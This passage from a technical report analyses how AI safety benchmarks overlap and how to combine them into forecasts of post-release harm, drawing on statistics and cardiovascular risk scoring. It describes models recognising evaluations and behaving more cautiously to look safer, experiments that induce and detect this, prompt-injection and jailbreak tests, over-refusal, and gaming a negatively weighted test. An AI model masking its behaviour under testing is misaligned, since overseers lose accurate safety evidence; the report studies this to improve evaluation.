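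Questions within a single benchmark also overlap a lot. A selected set of 25 questions ranked models on refusal strictness almost as the full set did (a correlation of 0.94), and 25 questions chosen at random did nearly as well (0.90). After the first few dozen questions, adding more of the same kind mainly reduces noise that is already small.

### Labels that don't predict agreement

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) covered many more tests but fewer models. The researchers ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They dropped eight of the benchmarks, four because the top models scored about the same as the median model and four because scores depended on how a model formatted its answers. They then labeled each test by what it claims to measure, such as "reasoning" or "refusal", and compared how the tests ranked the models.

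Capability tests with the same label mostly agreed, but safety tests with the same label often did not. The average correlation between tests with the same label was 0.29 higher for capability than for safety. Pairs of tests labelled refusal, bias or safety detection often had correlations near or below zero. The gap between capability and safety was 0.38 among the 26 newest models and 0.21 among the rest, so old, weak models can't explain it.

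Apart from summarisation, capability tests with different labels agreed as well as those with the same label, so a "reasoning" test and a "knowledge" test rank models in much the same way. The capability labels therefore don't correspond to separate traits, and neither do the safety labels, although safety tests agree less with one another.

Desai and colleagues also predicted whether a model would pass each question, using either one trait common to two tests or a separate trait for each. Separate traits improved the predictions by 0.012 for capability tests with the same label and by 0.032 for safety tests, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The improvement was largest, at 0.062, when one test measured refusal and the other over-refusal. Such tests may still measure one trait, because their average correlation was −0.42 and the single-trait model could not represent a trait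 that raises one score while lowering the other.

Some tests agree more closely with tests from another category than with tests from their own. BBQ, a test of social bias, describes a man and a woman who both go to the gym and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't say. A model may get this wrong because it is biased or because it reasons badly, and BBQ accuracy scores agreed more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. Developers often report BBQ accuracy as the only bias result for a new commercial model, so readers looking for evidence about bias may be getting the result of another reasoning test.

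On WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to answer 666 of 1,000 questions, and the scoring counted every refusal as a wrong answer. A low score can therefore mean that a model lacks the knowledge or that it refuses to reveal it. In the second case, someone who gets past the refusals could still obtain the knowledge.

### The effect of method

The bias tests provide the clearest evidence that method causes overlap. Several of them score racial and gender bias separately. Desai and colleagues found that one test's race and gender scores agreed with each other better than two tests' gender scores did, with a difference in average correlation of 0.72. This suggests that the scores mostly reflected which test they came from rather than the type of bias they were meant to measure.

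The evidence about graders is harder to interpret. In a comparison of refusal, reasoning and comprehension tests, having a language model as grader predicted agreement between two tests so well that a shared label added no predictive power. But every test with such a grader was a refusal test, and all but one of the refusal tests had one, so the effects of grader and topic are almost impossible to separate. The exception, a multiple-choice refusal test, grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with the other refusal tests. This suggests that how a test is graded matters more than its topic, but the evidence comes from only one test.

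Replacing the default grader with a different language model on four benchmarks barely changed the results. One grader's quirks are therefore unlikely to explain them, though two language models may well share some errors.

### Tests of agents

Agent-safety tests overlap even less. Wang and colleagues compared three with quite different tasks. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what other agents did and judges whether each was unsafe. InjecAgent tests whether an agent follows malicious instructions hidden in a tool's results, and AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful multi-step tasks when asked.

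R-Judge scores had a correlation of 0.30 with InjecAgent scores and 0.02 with AgentHarm scores, while the correlation between InjecAgent and AgentHarm was −0.33. Each comparison included 18 to 21 models. The R-Judge score here is the share of harmless records that the model correctly called harmless. In an analysis that also included two knowledge tests, the median correlation was 0.22, and parallel analysis kept no factors. Eighteen models are too few to rule out a common safety trait, but these data don't justify treating any one of the scores as a measure of general agent safety.

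A model can do well on one evaluation and badly on another. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, was the safest of 18 models on AgentHarm but the worst on R-Judge, where it called almost every harmless record unsafe. Its AgentHarm result may partly reflect a lack of ability, because the scoring treats a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe.

Correlations between evaluations can easily mislead when they are based on only a few models. With their first seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between R-Judge and AgentHarm, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety. The correlation disappeared when they used 18 models. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Even the correlation across all 18 was unstable, ranging from −0.22 to 0.39 depending on which developer's models they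 left out.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) had earlier compared 12 models on four benchmarks and also found little agreement among the benchmarks. It attributes this partly to differences in design, such as which tools the agent has and whether the score also rewards useful work. Of the 40 agent-safety benchmarks it classified, 24 measured safety alone, so an agent that does nothing could score well on them. Four benchmarks are too few to test whether design explains the disagreement.

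AgentHarm correlated with one other test, a jailbreak test, at 0.72 across 19 models after adjusting for knowledge, with a plausible range of 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, AgentHarm when the model acts as an agent and the jailbreak test in conversation. Both also used OpenAI graders, so the shared grading method may explain part of the correlation.

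### Near duplicates and loose labels

These findings conflict less than they seem to. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench give similar results because they use similar requests, formats and graders. In the larger study, "refusal" covers plain harmful requests but also multiple-choice questions, jailbreaks and requests in other languages. Even among the eight benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed, the five described as tests of refusing harm are spread over all three factors.

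Average correlations are therefore a poor guide to whether a particular test is redundant. Across all 28 pairs of those eight benchmarks, the average is only 0.10, because strong positive and negative correlations cancel out. A developer that saw only this figure might conclude that its tests hardly overlap, even though two of them are nearly the same. It should check how strong each pair's correlation is, whether positive or negative.

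A developer also can't assume that all of these figures apply to its own models. The 134 models in the factor analysis range from about 1 billion parameters to about 1 trillion, and correlations can change a lot depending on which models are sampled. Two tests whose scores correlate across such a wide range may not correlate across the few similar models that a developer is choosing between.

### New information or noise

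A low correlation is good news if each test measures something real that the other misses. But noise also lowers correlations. The standard formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B).

If two tests measure exactly the same trait and each has a reliability of 0.5, their observed correlation will be only 0.5, so a developer could easily mistake them for tests of different traits.

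Wang and colleagues largely ruled out the choice of questions as a source of noise in the agent-safety tests. They repeatedly split each test's questions into random halves and compared the models' scores on the two. The estimated reliabilities were between 0.96 and 0.99, so correcting for this noise would hardly change the low correlations. But they ran each model only once per test, and this check can't detect variation between runs or the effects of format changes like those in *Safety Under Scaffolding*.

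A test can also be reliable and measure something other tests don't, yet add little to predictions of harm. R-Judge's headline score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right. Answering "unsafe" every time earns an F1 of 0.69, higher than the scores of five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested. F1 would consistently give credit for this habit, and other tests might well not, but that difference would hardly help predict harm.

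Only outcome data can show whether a test that correlates weakly with those already in use adds useful information. It does if it improves the prediction of production rates. Otherwise, it may be measuring noise, a quirk of its format or a real trait unrelated to the harm in question. Wang and colleagues compared their tests with outside measures, but these were other tests, and the blackmail scenarios were fictional. They acknowledge that none of the measures estimates harm in deployment.

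### Why more tests don't cancel a shared error

Averaging several tests reduces noise but not shared error, which affects every test in the same direction. Evaluation awareness is probably the most worrying source of shared error, since GPT-5.2 could identify nearly all traditional evaluations as tests when asked. If a model behaves more cautiously whenever it recognises a test, every test it recognises will make it look safer than it is.

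Such an error harms prediction most when its size differs between models, as it did in OpenAI's test of respect for warnings. Suppose a model's score on each test is the sum of its real tendency to misbehave, an error that is the same in everything it recognises as a test, and noise that is new each time. Suppose also that these three components are uncorrelated across models and have variances of 1, 1 and 2 respectively. If the outcome measures the real tendency perfectly, the average of *k* tests has a validity of 1/√(1 + 1 + 2/*k*), compared with 1/√(1 + 2/*k*) without the shared error.

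| Number of tests averaged | Validity without shared error | Validity with shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.70 |

With the shared error, no number of tests can raise the validity above 0.71. The shared error also raises the correlation between any two tests from 0.33 to 0.50, so a release committee that looks for agreement would find the worse set of tests more reassuring.

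Fonseca Rivera and colleagues created this kind of error on purpose. They told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, then ran them on HarmBench. When the instruction applied to every question, the median model's score rose by 1.69. For a question with a discrimination of 1, this increase would raise the chance of a safe answer from 50% to 84%.

They then tried to detect the change with a standard check for improbable patterns of answers, such as failing easy questions while passing hard ones. It flagged 90% of runs in which the model was extra cautious only about the kind of harm it handled worst, but just 35% of runs in which it was cautious throughout. A model that is cautious throughout answers much like an ordinary but stricter model, so its pattern of answers is usually not improbable. Comparing the new score with the model's earlier, normal results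 caught 84% of the runs in which it was cautious throughout. This comparison wouldn't work for a new model that had recognised every test it had taken, because it would have no normal results.

Adding a test without the shared error helps much more than adding another test with it. In the same calculation, averaging one test that the model recognises with one equally noisy test that it doesn't recognise gives a validity of 0.67, about the same as averaging ten recognised tests. Deployment simulation is the obvious candidate for the unrecognised test, at least for ordinary chat.

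This assumes that the shared error is unrelated to a model's real tendency to misbehave. If riskier models tend to hide that tendency more, the maximum validity is lower. With a correlation of −0.5 between the error and the real tendency, even an unlimited number of recognised tests would have a combined validity of only 0.50.

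## What one more test adds to the prediction

The calculation with the shared error treated all tests as interchangeable. Real tests differ in validity, and some pairs overlap much more than others, so a developer needs to know what a particular test would add to the tests it already runs. With two tests, the second test's contribution depends on three correlations: the validity of each test and the overlap between them. This section treats these correlations as known exactly, although in practice a developer has to estimate them from a few models.

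### Two tests

Let r1 and r2 be the validities of Test 1 and Test 2, and r12 the overlap between them. If regression picks the best weights, the two tests together predict this share of the variation in the outcome:

R² = (r1² + r2² − 2·r1·r2·r12) / (1 − r12²).

With no overlap, this is r1² + r2², the sum of what each test predicts alone. With a positive overlap, that sum counts some information twice. The term 2·r1·r2·r12 corrects for this but subtracts too much. Dividing by 1 − r12², the share of the variation in either test that the other doesn't account for, makes up for the excess.

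The gain from adding Test 2 is easier to interpret:

gain in R² = (r2 − r1·r12)² / (1 − r12²).

The product r1·r12 is the validity Test 2 would have if it predicted the outcome only because it resembles Test 1. If Test 2's actual validity equals this product, it adds nothing to Test 1. In the invented data, Test B added nothing to Test A because B's validity was 0.67, which is 0.72 × 0.93.

The table shows the effect of overlap when Test 1 has a validity of 0.5 and Test 2 has a validity of 0.4. Test 1 alone has an R² of 0.25. The weights apply to scores measured in standard deviations.

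| Overlap | Weight of Test 1 | Weight of Test 2 | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| 0.95 | 1.23 | −0.77 | 0.31 |

Test 2 loses most of its benefit well before it duplicates Test 1. At an overlap of 0.6, it adds less than 2 percentage points, compared with 16 if the tests were unrelated. At 0.8 it adds nothing, because its overlap with Test 1 fully accounts for its 0.4 correlation with the outcome (0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4).

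Less overlap is better here because the validities stay fixed. *Impact of correlation of predictors on discrimination of risk models* shows that more overlap can improve prediction if each predictor's separate effect stays fixed instead. In its simulated populations, accuracy at ranking people by risk rose from 0.64 to 0.68 (where 0.5 is guessing) as the correlation between two harmful factors rose from −0.2 to 0.4. When people with one risk factor tend to have the other too, each factor alone becomes a better predictor. A developer choosing between two candidate tests with the same validity should still usually prefer the one that overlaps less with its current tests.

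### Negative weights

When the overlap is 0.9, Test 2's resemblance to Test 1 should give it a validity of 0.45, but its validity is only 0.40. The part of Test 2 that Test 1 doesn't account for must therefore correlate negatively with the outcome, so regression gives Test 2 a negative weight. Statisticians call this suppression. According to *Supsim* (Nazifi and Fadishei, 2022), the weaker test's weight is negative when the overlap exceeds r2/r1, which is 0.8 in this example.

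Suppose the graders of both tests tend to mark long answers as more harmful, the grader of Test 2 more strongly, and that answer length is unrelated to misbehaviour after release. If two models have the same score on Test 1, the one that scores higher on Test 2 probably writes longer answers, so less of its Test 1 score reflects willingness to cause harm. Subtracting part of the Test 2 score from the Test 1 score removes some of the error caused by length.

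A test can improve a forecast even if it doesn't predict the outcome on its own. According to *Suppression situations in psychological research* (1991), Horst noticed this in 1941 and named such variables suppressors because they suppress irrelevant variation in other predictors. In the earlier calculation, one test that the model recognised had a validity of 0.50. A perfect measure of the shared error alone would have a validity of zero, but adding it would raise the combined validity to 0.58, the same as for a test without the error. Even a rough measure of how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test could therefore improve a forecast.

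Statistical Horizons' *When do suppressor effects occur* argues that these effects may be more common than people expect. A developer that discards every test with low validity could lose a useful correction.

Still, a negative weight is risky to rely on. With an overlap of 0.9, the weight of Test 2 is −0.26 if its validity is 0.40, zero if it is 0.45, and +0.26 if it is 0.50. A developer that used the weight of −0.26 when the true validity was 0.50 would predict 21% of the variation, less than the 25% that Test 1 predicts alone. Few developers could measure validity precisely enough to distinguish 0.40 from 0.50.

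In an extreme example from Nazifi and Fadishei's simulated datasets, two predictors have correlations of −0.056 and −0.0004 with the outcome, but together they explain 99.9% of its variation. Their correlation with each other is −0.996 and their weights are about −17.7 each, so a tiny error in either score would make the prediction very inaccurate.

Negative weights also create a bad incentive. If a higher risk score on Test 2 lowers the forecast, a developer can make its model look safer by training it to get a higher risk score on that test. A release committee should probably accept a negative weight only if someone predicted it in advance and can explain what error it removes.

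### Many similar tests

For more than two tests, the general formula becomes unwieldy, but there is a simple version for tests that are equally good and equally similar. If a developer averages *k* tests, each with validity *v*, and every pair has an overlap of *r*, the average has a validity of

v · √(k / (1 + (k − 1)·r)).

As *k* grows, this approaches a ceiling of v/√r. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, credit the formula to Hogarth, who used it in 1978 to work out how many experts a decision maker should consult. The earlier table of recognised tests is the special case where *v* and *r* are both 0.5.

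The next table gives the validity of an average of tests that each have a validity of 0.4.

| Number of tests | Overlap 0.6 | Overlap 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Ceiling | 0.52 | 0.89 |

Two tests that overlap by 0.2 predict as well as an unlimited number that overlap by 0.6. With an overlap of 0.6, the second test adds 0.05 to the validity, and the next eight together add about another 0.05.

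The formula also limits how different good tests can be. Ten tests that each have a validity of 0.4 can't all be unrelated, because their average would then have a validity of 1.26, and the maximum is 1. Their average overlap must be at least 0.07.

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, the two refusal benchmarks with an overlap of 0.89, illustrate how little a second test can add in a typical set of AI evaluations. Nobody knows how well either predicts harm, but if each had a validity of 0.4, combining them would raise it to only 0.41. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend that evaluators check whether a new benchmark measures anything that their current set does not. They also warn that a plain average gives extra weight to any behaviour that several similar benchmarks measure.

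A weaker test can improve the prediction more than a stronger one if it overlaps less with the existing tests. If a developer has five tests, each with a validity of 0.4 and an overlap of 0.6 with each of the others, their average has a validity of 0.485. A sixth test like the others would raise this to 0.490. A test with a validity of only 0.25, but an overlap of 0.1 with each of the five, would raise it to 0.522 with the best weights. That is slightly more than the developer could get by adding any number of tests like the first five. Hogarth similarly concluded that adding an expert who lowers the group's average correlation can be better than adding the one with the best individual record.

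The same formula gives the value of repeating a test if *r* is the test's reliability. In an example from *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook on hiring, doubling the length of a test with a reliability of 0.50 raises its validity from 0.40 to 0.46.

Real tests never have exactly equal validity or overlap, but the formula seems to work even when its assumptions are not fully met. Broomell and Budescu describe thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine who forecast how many advertising pages the magazine would sell. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. According to the formula, averaging three forecasts should multiply the validity of a typical forecaster by 1.17, and averaging all thirteen should raise that multiple only to 1.26. Ashton, who studied these forecasters, confirmed the main predictions of Hogarth's model in 1986, even where the data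 violated some of its assumptions.

### Panels of AI judges

The closest evidence from AI systems comes from panels of judges, language models that grade the same answers and then vote. Researchers have the right answers, so they can measure how strongly the judges' errors correlate. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed how quickly such correlation reduces the value of additional sources. If the errors of *k* sources have an average correlation of *r*, the sources are as informative as k/(1 + (k − 1)·r) independent ones, and adding more sources can never raise that number above 1/r.

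In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven model families as judges on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had labelled each question, and the majority label counted as correct. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Five judges were equivalent to 1.96, and adding more judges with similarly correlated errors could not raise the figure above about 2.6.

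The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On a second dataset, the panel did worse than its best judge (77.7% against 84.2%). When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, although independent judges of that quality would almost never be unanimously wrong. Better methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap, even when Kohli gave those methods the correct answers.

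Some of these questions are ambiguous, and models may reasonably agree with one another against a narrow human majority. To account for this, Kohli grouped the questions by how much the human labellers disagreed, but this explained only 7% of the gap on the main dataset. A finer grouping explained 13.5%. The panel's results were similar on a task where judges choose the better of two answers, with the nine votes worth 2.0.

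The figures differ somewhat for other panels. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which made them worth 3.5 independent ones. *RoPoLL* (2026) measured correlations of 0.49 on two datasets and 0.71 on a third. At those correlations, even an unlimited panel would be worth only about 2.0 and 1.4 independent judges, respectively. Choosing judges from different families does not reliably solve the problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, family, prompt style and training seed (the random starting point of training) didn't explain most of the shared errors.

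These correlations are between judges grading the same item, while the overlap between two safety tests is a correlation across the models being tested, so the numbers don't apply to combining tests. But a developer that adds more language models to grade a test should expect little benefit after the first few.

### What R² hides when harm is rare

R² works well for an outcome that varies continuously from model to model, such as a production rate, but it is harder to interpret for a rare event that either happens or doesn't. Suppose 30 of 1,000 models cause a serious incident, and a test flags 27 of those 30 along with 97 of the other 970. The test catches 90% of the dangerous models with a false-alarm rate of 10%, but its R² is only 17%. If half of the models caused incidents and the test had the same two rates, its R² would be 64%. A low R² for a rare harm may therefore result more from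 the harm's rarity than from a weakness in the test.

A release committee also needs to know how a further test changes three things that R² combines into one number. Two of these are ranking, which is whether models that cause harm get higher forecasts than those that don't, and calibration, which is whether the forecasts match what happens. If forecasts are well calibrated, about 2% of the models given a 2% chance of an incident will have one. Doubling every forecast would leave the ranking unchanged but make calibrated forecasts too high.

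The third is the number of errors at the release threshold. If a developer releases any model with a forecast below 20 cases per 100,000 replies, a new test that changes a forecast from 3 to 6 doesn't change the decision, even if 6 is much closer to the true rate, but a test that changes a forecast from 18 to 22 does. Poor calibration can also cause errors. If every forecast is half the true rate, the developer will release models with true rates of up to 40.

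### Blood tests and heart disease

Doctors use a risk score to decide who should take drugs that prevent heart disease, and researchers have spent years studying, on a large scale, whether new biological measurements improve that score. The outcomes are fairly rare, the measurements overlap, and the decision depends on a threshold, much as a decision to release an AI model would.

Ritchie, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Combined clinical, metabolomic, and polygenic scores for cardiovascular risk prediction*, followed 297,463 people in the UK for up to ten years, and 8,919 (3.0%) had a first heart attack, stroke or other cardiovascular event. The researchers started with SCORE2, which predicts risk from age, sex, smoking, blood pressure and cholesterol. They added 11 ordinary blood tests, scores based on a large panel of molecules in the blood, and genetic scores.

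They measured ranking with the C-index, the probability that the score gave the higher risk to whichever of two people had an event first. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. SCORE2 alone scored 0.719. They also divided people into low, medium and high risk using the thresholds in European guidelines and counted who changed group. The last two columns give the share who moved up minus the share who moved down.

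| Added to SCORE2 | Gain in C-index | People with an event who moved up (net) | People without one who moved up (net) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic scores | 0.009 | 4.3% | 0.6% |
| Blood-molecule scores | 0.010 | 8.9% | 2.0% |
| 11 blood tests | 0.014 | 11.6% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.024 | 16.7% | 3.1% |

Together, the three additions raised the C-index by 0.024, about a quarter less than the 0.033 sum of their separate gains, because they overlap. The C-index doesn't show a difference between the genetic and blood-molecule scores. Both raised it by almost the same amount, but the blood-molecule scores moved twice as many people with events into a higher risk group, and over three times as many people without events.

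The percentages also apply to groups of very different sizes. A net 16.7% of the people with events is about 1,500 people, while a net 3.1% of everyone else is about 9,000. On net, the full set of measurements therefore wrongly moved up six people for each one it correctly moved up. Doctors could have produced some of this shift without new measurements by lowering the thresholds on the old score. But the new measurements did add information, because they improved the C-index, which depends on how people are ranked and not on where the thresholds are.

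A ratio of six to one may be acceptable for a cheap and fairly safe drug. Ritchie and colleagues modelled screening the UK population, assuming that the drugs prevent one event in five. They estimated that screening with all the measurements would prevent 376 events per 100,000 people, compared with 208 with SCORE2 alone. Either way, 22 people would be treated for each event prevented. An AI developer would have to weigh the consequences of delaying a safe model against those of releasing a dangerous one.

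The threshold can also affect which errors a new measurement corrects. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Disease Risk by Cardiac Biomarkers* tested a blood marker of strain on the heart. With a treatment threshold of 28% risk over 14 years, the marker improved the classification of 5.9% of the people who later fell ill, but didn't help with those who stayed well. With a threshold of 14%, it improved the classification of 4.6% of the people who stayed well, but didn't help with those who fell ill. The same AI evaluation could likewise help one company identify dangerous models and another clear safe ones, just because their release thresholds differ.

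A new measurement is most likely to change the decision for someone whose existing score is near a threshold. *Predictive Value of Updating Framingham Risk Scores with Novel Risk Markers* modelled adding four measurements to an American risk score and found that most people who changed risk group had been at intermediate risk. Only one of the four, a scan for calcium in the heart's arteries, made much difference.

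Different measures of added value can give conflicting results on the same data. In a study of 282 very old people (*NT-proBNP Best Predictor of Cardiovascular Events and Cardiovascular Mortality in Secondary Prevention*), adding a history of major cardiovascular disease to the usual risk factors raised the C-index from 0.59 to 0.60, which could easily be chance. But the net reclassification index, a popular alternative, showed a statistically significant improvement of 27%. The version used in the study counts every change of forecast in the right direction, however small, so it can be large even when few decisions would change.

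Versions of the index that count only moves between risk groups can also mislead when events are rare. *Incremental Effects of Endocrine and Metabolic Biomarkers and Abdominal Obesity* reports an index of 10.6% from adding biomarkers to a risk score for 3,602 people, of whom 99 died of cardiovascular disease. Adding the biomarkers moved 15 of those 99 to a higher risk group and 8 to a lower one, so a net improvement of seven people accounts for about two-thirds of the 10.6%. An AI developer that reports such an index should also publish the full table of which models changed risk group and how they behaved after deployment.

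The gain also depends heavily on the baseline. Ritchie and colleagues tested 277 blood measurements individually, and 66 improved on SCORE2. When they replaced SCORE2 with QRISK3, a British score that includes more medical history, only 16 improved on it. Comparing an AI evaluation with no other information, or with one weak benchmark, would exaggerate its value in the same way.

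## Estimating weights and gains from few models

To use these formulas, a developer must estimate the correlations and choose the weights from the few models that have both test results and a measured outcome. With so little data, a crude way of combining tests often predicts better than the method that would be best with unlimited data.

### Building a composite

A composite is one score formed by adding several test scores. To build one, a developer reverses any scale that runs in the opposite direction to the others. The developer then standardises each test by subtracting the mean across a reference set of models and dividing by the standard deviation. Without this step, a test scored from 0 to 300 would outweigh one scored from 0 to 1. The developer then chooses the weights, adds the weighted scores and checks the composite's predictions on models not used in any earlier step.

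Lopsided scores, such as rates that are near zero for most models and very high for one, may first need a logarithm or similar transformation. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a study in which such a change reversed the result. Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to predict bankruptcies and fitted an equation to each officer's judgements. He found that 77% of the officers predicted better than their own equations. Goldberg reanalysed the data after making the lopsided financial ratios more symmetrical, and 72% of the equations then predicted better than the officers.

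### The case for equal weights

Regression weights fit both the real pattern in the data and the noise. Dawes compared regression with the simplest alternative, giving every standardised predictor the same weight. The table shows three of his examples. The last three columns are correlations with the outcome.

| Outcome | People | Predictors | Regression, same data | Regression, new data | Equal weights |
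|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis | 861 | 11 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| First-year grades, Illinois | 90 | 10 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Faculty ratings, Oregon | 111 | 3 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.48 |

Regression predicted clearly better than equal weights with 861 patients, but equal weights did better in the two smaller groups. Dawes concluded that regression needs 15 to 20 observations per predictor before it predicts better than equal weights on new data. For eight AI evaluations, that would mean 120 to 160 models with measured outcomes. The rule is rough, since equal weights still did much better in the Oregon study, where the regression weights came from half the students, or about 18 per predictor.

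Equal weights do well partly because the exact weights often matter little. If X and Y are uncorrelated tests, the composites X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80. If X and Y correlate at 0.6, the composites correlate at 0.95. Equal weights also can't fit noise, because they don't depend on the data. Minimally Sufficient's *Notes on "The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression"* (2018) describes them as an extreme form of regularisation, which means accepting some systematic error in the weights in return for less random error. This trade is worthwhile when data are scarce and noisy, but not when they are plentiful.

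A developer can also use equal weights when it has no outcome data, as for most serious harms from AI. It only needs to know which tests matter and whether a higher score on each means more or less risk. Dawes thought that experts were good at judging this and bad at combining the results. In the Oregon study, the admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of only 0.19 with the later faculty ratings, although that comparison covered just 23 students. A release committee that combines test results by judgment could well have the same problem.

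Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, argued that equal weights lose little predictive accuracy even when the best weights are known. His theorem covers *k* uncorrelated predictors whose true weights are spread evenly over a range 0.5 wide. If each predictor is given the middle weight, the share of variation they predict falls by *k*/48 on average. (Wainer gives *k*/96 because his proof omits a factor of two.) With three predictors and true weights between 0.25 and 0.75, the share falls from about 81% to 75%, which hardly matters. AI evaluations are probably closer to a case with weaker predictors, where the true weights lie between 0 and 0.5. The same loss then lowers the share from 25% to 19%, which removes a quarter of the predictive value.

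### When equal weights fail

Adding useless tests to a composite lowers its validity. If two unrelated tests each have a validity of 0.4, their sum has a validity of 0.57. Adding six tests with zero validity, unrelated to each other and to the first two, reduces that to 0.28.

Tests that predict the outcome in opposite directions cancel out. For AI, the direction isn't always obvious, since a more capable model may make fewer harmful mistakes but be better at carrying out a harmful plan. Wainer advised discarding any predictor whose direction is unclear.

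An equally weighted sum counts one trait several times if it includes near-duplicate tests. Suppose a developer has a refusal test with a validity of 0.3 and an unrelated agent test with a validity of 0.4. With equal weights, their sum has a validity of 0.49. The developer then adds two more refusal tests, each with a validity of 0.3, and every pair of refusal tests has an overlap of 0.9. The validity of the sum falls to 0.42, because the refusal tests now account for about nine-tenths of its variance. If the developer instead averages the three refusal tests, standardises the average and adds it to the agent test, the validity is 0.50.

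Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, tested an automatic version of this grouping on developer-reported scores from 148 benchmarks and 354 model configurations. Their method gives less weight to benchmarks whose descriptions resemble those of many others. When they entered existing benchmarks several times, the average model moved 1.95 places in the ranking with equal weights and 0.63 places with their method.

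Yet the two methods predicted how models would rank on benchmarks left out of the fit about equally well, and their correlations differed by only about 0.002. Nearly all sensible weights may do well at this task if the benchmarks largely measure general capability. Safety tests agree less with each other, so the choice of weights could matter more for them. Lin and Lin did not test how well either method predicts behaviour after release.

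### Regularised weights and factor scores

Regularised regression is a compromise between equal weights and ordinary regression. The most common form, ridge regression, minimises the average squared error plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights. In the earlier example of two tests with an overlap of 0.9 and validities of 0.5 and 0.4, ordinary regression gave weights of 0.74 and −0.26. Ridge regression with λ = 0.2 gives 0.38 and 0.05.

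If the estimated validities are right, the ridge weights predict 24% of the variation and the ordinary weights 26%. If Test 2's true validity is 0.5, the ridge weights predict 26% and the ordinary weights only 21%. By using ridge weights, the developer gives up a little accuracy if the estimates are right, but is protected against a plausible error in them.

A very strong ridge penalty makes each test's weight proportional to its own validity, not equal to the others, so near duplicates still count several times. Penalising differences between the weights instead keeps them close to equal. Using the data to choose the size of the penalty can also fit noise, so with few models it is safer to set it in advance.

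The weights in a factor score come from the correlations among the tests. Estimating them requires no outcome data, so a developer can use many more models, including ones that nobody has monitored after release. But a factor measures whatever the tests have most in common, which may be unrelated to the harm. With the three refusal tests and one agent test, the first factor gives the agent test zero weight.

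The table compares the methods on those four tests. The two regression rows are approximate averages over many possible samples of models.

| Composite | Validity |
|---|---|
| First factor only | 0.31 |
| Regression fitted to 20 models | about 0.4 |
| Equal weights for all four tests | 0.42 |
| Regression fitted to 100 models | about 0.48 |
| Equal weights after averaging the refusal tests | 0.50 |
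| Best possible weights | 0.51 |

How a factor method handles missing scores also has a large effect on its accuracy. In Lin and Lin's larger comparison, about 90% of the possible scores were missing. Plain averages of standardised scores predicted rankings on held-out benchmarks with a correlation of 0.77. A simple factor score that filled in missing results with averages had a correlation of only 0.65, while one that used just the reported results reached 0.82.

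### How few models inflate R²

Regression will fit even random numbers if it includes enough tests. If a regression uses *p* useless tests to predict the outcomes of *n* models, its expected R² is *p*/(*n* − 1). With 20 models and eight tests, that is 8/19, or about 0.42.

The usual correction is

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²)(*n* − 1)/(*n* − *p* − 1).

With the same 20 models and eight tests, an observed R² of 0.50 gives an adjusted R² of about 0.14. The next table shows how quickly the problem shrinks with more models. Its last column shows how much estimating the weights, rather than knowing the best ones, adds to the squared error on new models, assuming normally distributed scores.

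| Models | Expected R² from 8 useless tests | Adjusted value of an R² of 0.50 | Extra squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 80% |
| 50 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 20% |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 9% |
| 200 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 4% |

Even the adjusted figure overstates how accurate the developer's forecasts will be, because it estimates how well the best weights would predict, and the developer only has the weights it fitted. If the eight tests could predict 14% of the variation with the best weights, forecasts from weights fitted to 20 models would have squared errors about 55% larger than always guessing the average would.

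The invented data on six models at the start of this report show the same thing. Tests A and C together accounted for 65% of the variation in the outcome. But if we predict each model's outcome using a regression fitted to the other five, the squared errors add up to 1,524, compared with 783 if we guess the average of the other five.

Adjusted R² also doesn't account for tests that the developer tried and dropped. If a developer tries 50 useless, unrelated tests on 20 models, about half the time the strongest will have a correlation with the outcome of at least 0.54, positive or negative. Reporting that test's R² as if it had been the only candidate would badly overstate its value, so the check on new models has to cover the choice of tests as well as the weights.

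### Holding out whole families

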